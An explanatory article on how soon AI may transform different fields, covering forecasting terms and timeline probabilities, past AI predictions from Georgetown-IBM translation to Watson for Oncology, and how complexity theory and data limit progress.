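# How soon AI will transform different fields, and how data and algorithms limit the pace

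## What counts as transformative change, and what a timeline states

Artificial intelligence (AI) changes some kinds of work within months and leaves others largely unchanged for decades. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI system Claude, proved the hypothesis in November 2026. This conjecture about prime numbers had been open since 1859. Yet no company sells a robot that does general housework on its own. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that NEO, a humanoid that 1X builds for the home, still lacks the reliable autonomy that everyday chores require.

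### Three events behind one forecast

Forecasts of how soon AI will change the world's work differ by decades, partly because forecasters are dating different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the forecasting literature for the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes three such events. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed and checked it. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but the same three events occur in any single field.

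A capability is something an AI system can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it for that. It first appears when one system has it, most likely inside the company that built that system. Deployment is regular use for real work, and RAND counts a capability as deployed once it is part of widely used products or working routines. The onset of transformation comes later, when the effects on productivity, employment or national security grow large enough to measure.

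"Onset" means that AI has begun to have a measurable effect on a field, which can happen while most people in the field still work as before. Change in a field is transformative when people do most of the field's work differently and the difference shows in its output, costs or jobs. The phrase "transformative AI" usually refers to a much larger change. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition, which many forecasting models adopt, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI could transform translation without changing the world that much.

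The sentence "AI will replace drivers by 2030" could describe three different changes. It might mean that some vehicle will be able to drive ordinary roads with nobody at the wheel, which has already happened. It might mean that driverless vehicles will be in regular service, carrying passengers or freight. This is true in some cities and false in most, so the date depends on how many cities the speaker has in mind. Or it might mean that machines will do most of the driving that people are now paid to do, which is what taxi drivers fear. Someone could consistently believe that the first change has already happened, that the second will come in 2032 and that the third will come in 2055. Two people who agree on all the facts could therefore still disagree about whether the sentence is true.

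In RAND's example, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, since computer scientists typically forecast when AI will reach a capability, while economists forecast when it will transform the economy.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to most of those who could use it, lies between the two. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives a legal example using terms from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Creating a new language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

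People disagree about how long the gaps between the stages last. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. The comparison somewhat favors ChatGPT, because opening an account takes a minute and requires no commitment, whereas rewiring a factory required a substantial investment. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike electricity, might help with its own deployment, and they advise against assuming that the old gaps will hold.

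### Reading a timeline

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date by which a stated change will have happened. People often reduce it to a single year, which loses much of the information. Suppose a forecaster estimates when driverless vehicles in some country will cover at least half of the miles that people now drive for pay. The forecaster's estimates, invented for this example, are as follows:

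| By the end of | Probability that it has happened |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2035 | 30% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2050 | 75% |
| 2065 | 90% |

The median is 2040, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The 80% range runs from 2030 to 2065, which leaves a 10% chance that the event comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later or never. The range extends ten years before the median and twenty-five years after it. This is natural, because the event can be delayed for a very long time but can't happen before today.

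A median of 2040 means the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening by then, not that they expect it in that year. The table puts 20 percentage points on the five years from 2036 to 2040, or about four on each, so the event very probably won't happen in 2040 itself. Somebody planning ten or twenty years ahead from 2026 needs the probabilities for 2036 and 2046. Linear interpolation between the table's rows gives 34% by 2036 and 65% by 2046.

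If 2035 ends and the event has not happened, the 30% probability assigned to the years up to then is ruled out, and the remaining 70% is rescaled to 100%. Half of 70 is 35, so the new median is the year when the old table reached 30 + 35 = 65%, which is 2046. The median is now six years later, although the forecaster made no mistake and learned only that the event has not happened yet. A date that moves later therefore does not by itself prove that the forecaster is bad.

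A timeline needs to state the event clearly, because small changes in wording can move the estimate by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two phrases that most lay readers would take to mean the same thing. Even when the definition is fixed, asking the question differently can shift the estimates by ten to fifteen years.

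Forecasting websites avoid the vagueness by specifying conditions that somebody can check. In early 2026, the community at one of them, Metaculus, predicted AGI by about 2033, but the conditions there are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

### Models, training data and benchmarks

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. It takes an input (a photograph, a question, a car's sensor readings) and computes an output (a diagnosis, an answer, a turn of the wheel). Engineers train the model on examples rather than writing the rules that connect the two. They run it on the examples, measure the error in its output, and have a program adjust the numbers slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process many millions of times.

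Those examples are the training data. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, train mostly on text. They first learn to predict the next word, and later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic checks mark as good. What a model learns depends on what its examples contain. If all the X-rays in the training data come from one hospital, the model learns patterns specific to that hospital's machines and patients along with the signs of disease, and it may do worse at other hospitals.

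A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with scored answers that researchers use to compare AI systems. One of the best known, Massive Multitask Language Understanding, consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. The model GPT-3 got about 44% of them right in 2020. By 2024 several models had passed 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score, and the test was no longer much use for comparing them.

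Benchmarks measure capability, so a high score does not show whether the other two stages have been reached. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides on his work with Kapoor, stresses that there is a big gap between models and products, so evaluating a model does not show whether anything built on it is useful. A legal research tool, for example, needs access to the right databases, a way to show where each answer came from, and a price that firms will pay, none of which an exam score measures.

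### Three brakes

Scarce or bad data can prevent AI from gaining a capability. The web contains an enormous amount of text but hardly any data on what hands feel and do while loading a dishwasher. In other areas, records are plentiful but full of gaps and wrong labels. Text is also finite, and Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that language models will use up the stock of good, public, human-written text some time between 2026 and 2032. It is not yet known whether model-generated text can replace it. People can often ease these shortages by spending the money and time to collect the missing data.

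Other problems are too hard to compute, even when they can be stated fully on a single page. A van with 20 deliveries can make them in about 2.4 quintillion different orders, and a twenty-first stop multiplies that number by 21. Clever methods avoid checking every order and often find very good routes. But nobody knows a method that quickly finds a guaranteed best route for every large set of stops. With the methods that do guarantee the best route, a faster computer can handle only a few more stops in the worst case.

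Adoption is slow even after the capability exists. Regulators want proof, insurers want to know who pays when something goes wrong, and staff have to learn new routines, which they may resist. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

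One way to identify what limits AI's progress in a field is to imagine removing that limit. If a robotics firm had a billion recorded hours of housework, its robots would probably improve quite soon. If the delivery company had a billion solved routes, it might plan better days for its drivers, but it would be no closer to guaranteeing the best route. Even a flawless air traffic control system would require years of certification and staff retraining. Many fields face more than one limit at a time, so laboratory breakthroughs often disappoint the people waiting for them.

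### Decades or a few years

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow", on a timescale of decades (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). In their account, a technology passes through four steps: new methods, products, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Each step has its own speed limit, so the effects stay gradual even if capabilities advance quickly. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is the most detailed statement of the opposite view. In the scenario, the turning point comes when AI systems take over AI research. Better AI then speeds up the work that produces better AI, and years of progress happen in months.

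These views differ on how fast capabilities improve and on how fast existing capabilities spread through the economy, two questions that Sarma and colleagues keep separate. A person can expect rapid progress in the laboratories and still expect the economy to change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is anywhere near improving itself in this way, but their case does not depend on that doubt. They respond to the feedback loop argument that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving its design cannot remove them. Those who expect rapid diffusion answer that a capable enough system would adapt to each workplace, learn on the job and solve the problems of its own deployment.

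Which of them is right probably depends on the obstacle. A firm that won't reorganise itself around a clumsy tool may adopt a system that requires no reorganising. But if a drug trial must follow patients for two years, using a more capable system to design the drug won't shorten the trial.

Capability tests are the most plentiful evidence, but they are less decisive than one might hope. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a disappointing new model should not persuade anyone of their view and that a new breakthrough should not dissuade anyone from it. This position is consistent, but it means that capability results, which arrive fastest, cannot test their thesis. They also told the *AI 2027* side that the world of 2027 would look pretty much like that of 2025. Mathematics already looks different, though they could fairly answer that a proof demonstrates a capability and that their claim was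 about the world.

Kokotajlo's record gives some support to separating technical predictions from predictions about society. In 2021 he wrote a forecast of the years up to 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who are critical of his views, call its technical predictions eerily accurate. Its predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong, as he has conceded.

Evidence about diffusion has to come instead from service records, trials that compare people working with and without an AI tool, surveys of adoption, and statistics on jobs and productivity. This evidence is hard to interpret in the early years. Flat productivity figures could mean that AI is spreading slowly, but productivity was also flat in the first decades of electric power. Sarma and colleagues therefore doubt that current figures can settle the question.

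The most direct measure of the feedback loop is the share of AI research that AI carries out, together with any resulting gain in the speed of progress. Both are necessary because a laboratory might automate half of its work merely to keep up its old pace. The best data are the companies' internal productivity figures and records of code changes, which outsiders cannot see. Much of what the public hears comes from researchers at the same companies, who have reasons to play up how much AI contributes.

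## Past promises about AI and what became of them

People have been predicting when advances in AI will happen for more than seventy years, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Some of the earliest predictions were about machine translation, where a very small demonstration raised high hopes.

### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in a sentence, and the machine printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), on the front page of the New York Times, reported that IBM would now design a machine specially for translating, which should be ready in three to five years. The Georgetown scholars expected to finish the linguistic work by then. Léon Dostert, who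 led them, went further, saying in the Christian Science Monitor that in five years, perhaps three, electronic translation might well be "an accomplished fact" in important areas of several languages.

*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a tiny program with six rules and a dictionary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. Each item carried numerical codes. The stem "ugl-", for example, could mean "angle" or "coal", so its code sent the program to the next item, the ending, whose code settled the choice. The program never chose between more than two English equivalents, and its rules used only neighbouring items. The sample sentences included no negatives, questions or compound sentences, and the team had written some of the dictionary entries and codes specifically for them. When a full project was funded in 1956, the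 Georgetown researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and dropped it.

Ten years after the demonstration, the American agencies funding this research asked for a review, which the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) published as *Language and Machines* (1966). The committee took machine translation to mean useful output with no human editing. Nobody had achieved this for general scientific text, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of it. When Georgetown tried to produce useful output in 1962, people had to correct it, and the corrected translation took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

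The committee also cited a test in which readers of uncorrected machine translations in physics worked 21% more slowly than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Errors in the samples explain why. In an article on space biology, one system listed "onion/bow" among the plants, because the Russian word *luk* means both, and translated the phrase for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics".

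A human translator knows that an article about seeds is unlikely to mention archery. The translation programs had no such knowledge, and nobody knew how to write enough of it down as rules. In that sense they lacked data, though the computers of the day couldn't have used much of it. The 1954 program ran in about nine kilobytes of fast memory. Adoption was also a problem, because a machine that needed a human editor was competing with translators who were already cheap and available. The US Employment Service listed about 500 translators who wanted work, but it had no requests for a full-time one.

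Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the sponsors had already been growing more pessimistic and cutting funds for four or five years, although ALPAC often gets the blame for ending the research. The committee wanted the study of language by computer to continue, and its chairman recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on it.

The committee was less fair when it printed sentences from 1954 beside output from 1964 and remarked that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins objects that the 1954 program was a showcase built for a small set of sentences, so comparing it with full-scale systems was invalid. This is a sound defence of the later systems, which were attempting something much harder, but it also supports the committee's other complaint, that the early results had been "deceptively encouraging".

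### General problem solving

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, delivered Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in November 1957. The paper made four predictions, which are reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

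Simon and Allen Newell based their confidence on a program they had written with their colleague J. C. Shaw. It found proofs of theorems in logic by using rules of thumb, or heuristics, to decide which steps to try. Simon and Newell believed the same approach would work on the messy problems that executives solve by judgement.

The mathematician Richard Bellman (1958) disagreed with Simon and Newell in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, and offered forecasters a mock rule, the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." In *Letter to the Editor---Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) took the charge to be that their predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and answered each adjective in turn. Simon did not become more cautious. In 1965 he forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work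 a man can do", according to *Herbert A. Simon*, a page in AGIRecord's online collection of failed predictions.

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. The theorem is harder to date. A program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra in 1996, but a strict judge might not consider that important and might instead count the Riemann hypothesis, which, Torres reported, Levent Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026. Simon's theorem prediction was therefore off by either 29 or 59 years, depending on the judge.

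By the early 1970s the British Science Research Council was receiving so many applications for AI research that it asked an outsider, the Cambridge applied mathematician James Lighthill, to assess the field. After two months of reading and corresponding, he concluded in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) that discoveries in no part of the field had produced the major impact that researchers had promised. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs in an English county club. A much-admired program by Terry Winograd could converse about coloured blocks on a table, but it ran slowly even on a large computer, and Lighthill doubted that its method would extend to a wider world.

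Lighthill singled out one general cause, the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possible combinations grows so fast with the size of a program's knowledge base that it cancels the benefit of a faster computer. This was a good diagnosis for general problem solvers but only partly right for chess, where more computing power was most of what programs needed. Lighthill described the chess programs of 1972 as scoring positions with a formula that people had constructed and using the computer's speed to look a few moves ahead. Deep Blue worked in roughly the same way, but it examined about 200 million positions a second.

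His other judgements are similarly mixed. He agreed with those who thought it unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn from a large body of knowledge before the end of the twentieth century, and none appeared. He also wrote that machine recognition of handwriting looked "completely out of reach", yet by the late 1990s neural networks were reading handwritten amounts on American bank cheques. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, in comments published with the report, complained that Lighthill had treated basic research on intelligence as merely a bridge between automation and brain science. The report still destroyed much of the British academic establishment's confidence in AI, and the next attempt at a major programme came only in 1982.

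### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Lighthill had noticed that programs did well when their programmers built in detailed knowledge of one narrow subject. Companies applied this idea in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that follow hundreds or thousands of if-then rules drawn from human specialists.

The best known of these systems was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers ordering one of Digital's computers had to choose among thousands of parts, and a missing cable could delay an installation. XCON checked each order, added missing parts and worked out where everything went. Digital began using it in 1980. It worked as promised, and estimates of the savings later in the decade range from $25 million to $40 million a year.

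XCON needed constant maintenance. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that the system had about 6,200 rules, and that roughly half of them changed every year because Digital kept bringing out new products. Somebody had to write each change by hand and check that it did not break the other rules. Digital handled enough orders to pay for a permanent team, but a company with a smaller problem had the same kind of work and much less to gain from it. XCON worked and was in regular use, but expert systems did not spread through business in the same way as expected, because of the running cost of maintaining knowledge by hand.

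Japan's government invested more heavily in the same idea. In 1982 its trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $400 million (approximately) plan to build computers that would reason over large stores of knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. The engineers built working machines that ran many steps of logical inference in parallel, along with the software for them. But people still had to supply the knowledge by hand, and ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted special ones. When the ten years ended in 1992, the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

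### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by beating two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The next year IBM began working with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, on Watson for Oncology, a product that would recommend treatments so that any hospital could draw on the expertise of Sloan Kettering's specialists. In 2017 IBM said the product would cover at least 12 types of cancer, accounting for 80% of cases worldwide, by the end of the year.

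In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents showing that the system's training relied on "synthetic" cases, or invented patients, rather than the records of many thousands of real ones. Sloan Kettering's doctors had chosen the treatment for each case. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. A system trained on such cases can learn which treatments a few doctors in New York prefer, but not which treatments work better, because the cases include no outcomes.

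Hospitals elsewhere compared its advice with their own doctors' decisions. The two agreed in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases at Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, but in only 49% of 656 colon cancer cases at Gil Medical Center in South Korea. Part of the difference reflects local practice, including which drugs a country's insurers pay for. Agreement is also an odd measure of success, because a system that always agrees with doctors changes no decisions, and the agreement rate does not show who was right when they differ. Neither comparison could show whether patients lived longer.

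IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022. The business had failed mainly because of problems with its data. IBM made the failure worse by selling a system based on one hospital's practices to hospitals with different patients, drugs and budgets.

### Late arrivals and an early one

Machine translation did arrive. Around 1990 a group at IBM stopped writing grammar rules and had a computer use the English and French records of the Canadian parliament to estimate how words and phrases tend to be translated. Google put a statistical system online in 2006 and began replacing it with neural networks in 2016. Nobody had to write a rule to distinguish onions from bows, because the programs learned such distinctions from millions of translated sentences.

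ALPAC was therefore right that nothing was in immediate prospect. Victor Yngve of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was also right when he told the committee that fully automatic translation would "some day" be feasible and economical, and that nobody could say how soon. Dostert had the right goal but missed the date by about half a century. A forecaster in 1966 who studied only the existing translation programs would have had little chance of foreseeing the change, because it depended on digital text and cheap computing that came from outside those programs.

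The same blind spot can make a forecast too pessimistic. Go has far more possible moves per turn than chess, and programmers had never found a good formula for scoring a position. In 1997, a few months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a computer a hundred years or longer to beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years in an interview with *Wired*, though he added that he disliked making predictions.

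It took less than two years. In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its neural networks had learned to evaluate positions, a skill nobody had managed to write down as rules, by training on about 30 million positions from human games and then on games against itself. Hut and Coulom understood Go, but they based their estimates on the methods they knew, as ALPAC had, and in Go a new method was about to arrive.

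It was also unusually easy for AI to beat expectations in Go. The game's rules are exact, a computer can score the result, and a program can generate as many practice games as its owners can afford. Cancer treatment has none of these advantages. It would be a mistake to infer from AlphaGo that forecasts in medicine are also too slow, or from Watson that forecasts about board games are too fast.

### What famous failures can show

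Histories of AI often cite the Georgetown, Simon and Watson promises because they failed so publicly. These examples can't show how often such promises fail, because nobody has counted the ones that came true.

Successes also tend to stop being called AI, or are never called AI at all. Lighthill described an automatic landing system for large aircraft that performed better than human pilots. The regulator had demanded convincing evidence that its failure rate was below one in ten million. He also mentioned a commercial machine that analysed microscope images. He classed both as conventional engineering, and therefore as competitors that AI had failed to beat. If he had counted them as AI, his survey of automation would have looked much more positive.

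Simon's reputation as a forecaster depends on which predictions people remember, and his chess prediction is quoted far more often than his 1960 essay on what corporations would look like in 1985. In that essay, he expected people to keep their greatest advantage over machines in flexible problem solving, flexible use of the senses and hands, and walking over rough ground. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that these predictions "hold up remarkably well" and calls the essay somewhat neglected.

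Mistaken dismissals are even harder to find, because people who ignore a technology seldom publish a dated prediction. The journalist Dylan Matthews is unusual in having written about his own, in *The AI people have been right a lot*. He had thought that acquaintances who staked their careers on AI were making a pretty bad bet, and he now says he bungled it.

People use the word "hype" for claims that were impossible, claims that were merely early, and claims that were true of a demonstration but not of a product. Simon's chess forecast and many promises about driverless cars were early. The Fifth Generation's planners wanted machines that could converse, translate and draw on a large store of knowledge. That is a fair description of today's language models, although they owe almost nothing to the project's methods. An investor in 1982 who was right about the direction but wrong about the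 date still lost money, though the direction matters more to someone asking whether a thing can be done at all.

### Counting dated predictions

A less selective approach is to collect every prediction one can find. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which predicted when AI would reach roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the source gave a range.

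The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Forecasters still favoured dates 16 to 25 years ahead for human-level AI, the range given in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those that had already failed. They also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

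The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace pointed out in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the public data had no column for expertise. The column used for the comparison recorded how a person had reached a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of its eight answers. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and several others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* and noted that Grace could find the error because the data were public.

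Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their predictions are no longer alike. People who worked on general AI expected it soonest, perhaps because they knew more or because optimists choose that work. After the correction, every group except "others" still favored predictions of 10 to 25 years.

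Better labels would not make the count of failures a good measure of accuracy, because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012. Every prediction that had come due by then was bound to be wrong, and to have been too early. A 1970 prediction that it would take sixty years could not yet be counted as a failure or a success. The 95 predictions are therefore weak evidence of how accurate forecasters were, though they are good evidence that forecasters disagreed.

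AI Impacts (2015) used an edited version of the same data and found some evidence that the pioneers were especially hopeful. The six earliest predictions all expected a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64. Later forecasters gave fairly similar waiting times across different periods, though most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

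AI Impacts also compared these public statements with surveys of similar people. Survey respondents gave dates about a decade later, presumably because people who volunteer a prediction tend to have something exciting to announce. Volunteered dates are therefore a skewed sample of opinion, but the survey answers could not yet be shown to be more accurate, since most of their dates were still in the future. Some of the dates in one early survey have now passed. Donald Michie questioned computer scientists in the early 1970s, and the answers suggest that most of them correctly did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The original database counted this survey as one prediction, although it covered about ten times as many people as the known public forecasts from before 1980.

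## What complexity theory says about problems computers cannot solve quickly

Lighthill's combinatorial explosion is a subject of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Theorists can sometimes prove that a problem is hard for every possible program, including any AI. These theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which few fields need, so they are weaker evidence than they seem when people cite them as a reason to expect that some fields will stay closed to AI.

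### Growth, and a tour of twenty cities

Suppose one program needs n³ steps to handle n items and another needs 2ⁿ. An extra item adds a little to n³ but doubles 2ⁿ. At a billion steps a second, the programs take this long:

| Items (n) | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.008 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | 0.06 milliseconds | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 80 | 0.5 milliseconds | 38 million years |

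An algorithm, the step-by-step procedure that a program follows, runs in polynomial time if its steps grow no faster than some fixed power of n, the number of items in its input, such as n³. Theorists count polynomial algorithms as fast and exponential ones, such as those that take 2ⁿ steps, as slow. The convention is crude, since n¹⁰⁰ is also polynomial, but it gives a good idea of how much a faster computer will help. A machine 1,000 times faster handles ten times as many items in the same time if the program takes n³ steps, but only about ten more items if it takes 2ⁿ.

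Finding the best route for a delivery van is a case of the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 20 cities there are 19 choices for the first stop after home, 18 for the next, and so on, giving 19 × 18 × … × 1 possible orders. Each tour has the same length in both directions, so only half of them need checking, about 6 × 10¹⁶. At a billion tours a second, that takes roughly two years. A computer 1,000 times faster could check every tour of 22 cities in that time, but 23 cities would take it almost 18 years.

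In 1962 Richard Bellman published a method that finds the shortest tour without checking every one, as did Michael Held and Richard Karp. The method finds the best route through each small group of cities and reuses those results for larger groups. For n cities, this takes about 2ⁿ steps multiplied by a small power of n. Twenty cities take less than a second, but sixty would still take more than 100,000 years.

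More than sixty years later, no known algorithm for ordinary computers improves on the 2 in 2ⁿ for every set of distances, according to *Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More* (Miyamoto, 2026). Miyamoto's quantum algorithm reduces the growth from 1.73ⁿ to about 1.71ⁿ, which is still exponential. A machine a thousand times faster could handle about 13 more cities with this algorithm, compared with 10 more under 2ⁿ growth.

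### P, NP and NP-hardness

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. "Is there a tour shorter than 3,000 kilometres?" is also in NP, since a computer can quickly add up the distances on a proposed tour. But nobody knows a quick way to check, in general, that a tour is the shortest of all.

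Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse is also true, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Theorists prove this by reduction, a quick way of translating one problem into another. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that every problem in NP translates into satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values makes a formula true, where the formula consists of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". Others then translated SAT into further problems. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives several examples, including colouring a map with three colours, the travelling salesman problem, and finding 300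 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Tens of thousands of such problems are equivalent, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none do.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow published that post. He believes that P ≠ NP and that he won't live to see a proof "by man or machine". A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he sees no good approach. One reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that mathematicians eventually proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, although it also required ruling out every possible arrangement.

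The theorist Scott Aaronson is more hopeful of a proof. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%, and Basu and Sabin quote him a day later as feeling "in my bones" that a proof is not far off. Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart that theorists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Fortnow's pessimism deserves somewhat less weight because he admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that less than five years earlier he had failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs for him.

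Settling whether P = NP may matter less to industry than to mathematics. Most computer scientists already assume that P ≠ NP, so a proof would only confirm their view. Even if someone proved that P = NP, the resulting algorithm might be too slow to use.

### Why practice is easier than the worst case

If P ≠ NP, every exact algorithm for an NP-hard problem is slow on some cases. But such an algorithm may still be fast on the cases that come up in practice.

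In 2025 researchers found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes a 178-day tour, a proof that none is shorter, and a table of 3.4 billion walking times, one for each pair of bars. The largest problem of this kind that University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* lists as solved has 85,900 points. It came from chip design at Bell Laboratories, and researchers solved it in 2005 and 2006.

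Such a proof narrows the gap between an upper and a lower limit on the length of the shortest tour until they meet. Any tour the program finds gives an upper limit. Dropping some rules, such as the requirement that the route form a single loop, gives an easier problem whose answer can't be longer than the shortest tour, so it gives a lower limit. The program then adds rules back, a few at a time, to raise the lower limit. When the limit stops rising, the program splits the problem in two, for instance by requiring a certain link in one half and forbidding it in the other. For the Korean bars, the search involved only 2,121 subproblems, according to the University of Waterloo. The whole calculation took three months on many processors, the equivalent of 44 years on one.

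Hardly any business needs proof that its route is the shortest possible. In a forum thread that geeknews started about the Korean tour, a reader quotes the same team's result for 1.33 billion stars, a tour at most 0.38% longer than the shortest possible. A delivery company would lose more time at one badly timed traffic light than it would from a gap that small.

SAT has a similar history. Engineers turn questions about chips and software, such as whether two circuits always give the same output, into formulas that often have hundreds of thousands of variables and sometimes millions. The number of ways to set a million variables has about 301,000 digits, yet modern solvers settle many such formulas within minutes or hours. A solver sets one variable, works out what follows, and repeats this until it reaches a contradiction. It then traces which settings caused it, adds a condition that forbids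 that combination, and backs up. This works because real circuits have structure, so one added condition can eliminate an enormous number of combinations.

A logical formula's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. For example, a formula stating that 20 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 19 holes needs just 380 variables. A child can see by counting that this is impossible, but a basic SAT solver may fail to solve it. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the method of reasoning behind these solvers, needs exponentially many steps on such formulas.

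A problem with a huge number of possible solutions isn't necessarily hard. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, gives the example of pairing n men with n women who are willing to date them. There are n! possible pairings, but an algorithm taught in introductory courses finds a complete set of couples, if there is one, in polynomial time. The combinatorial explosion Lighthill described therefore makes a problem hard only if no shortcut avoids the search.

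Even good approximate answers can be hard to compute quickly. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model proved the unique games conjecture, from which theorists had already derived many limits on approximation. For example, suppose a museum wants to watch every corridor with as few guards as possible, posted at the junctions. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number of guards. The proof implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee a result noticeably better than twice the minimum for every floor plan, unless P = NP. Any particular museum can probably come much closer to the minimum.

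### Where hardness does bite

Fortnow asked in November what P = NP would let people do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. But two important kinds of calculation are still hard in practice, and as far as anyone knows, they could stay hard even if P = NP.

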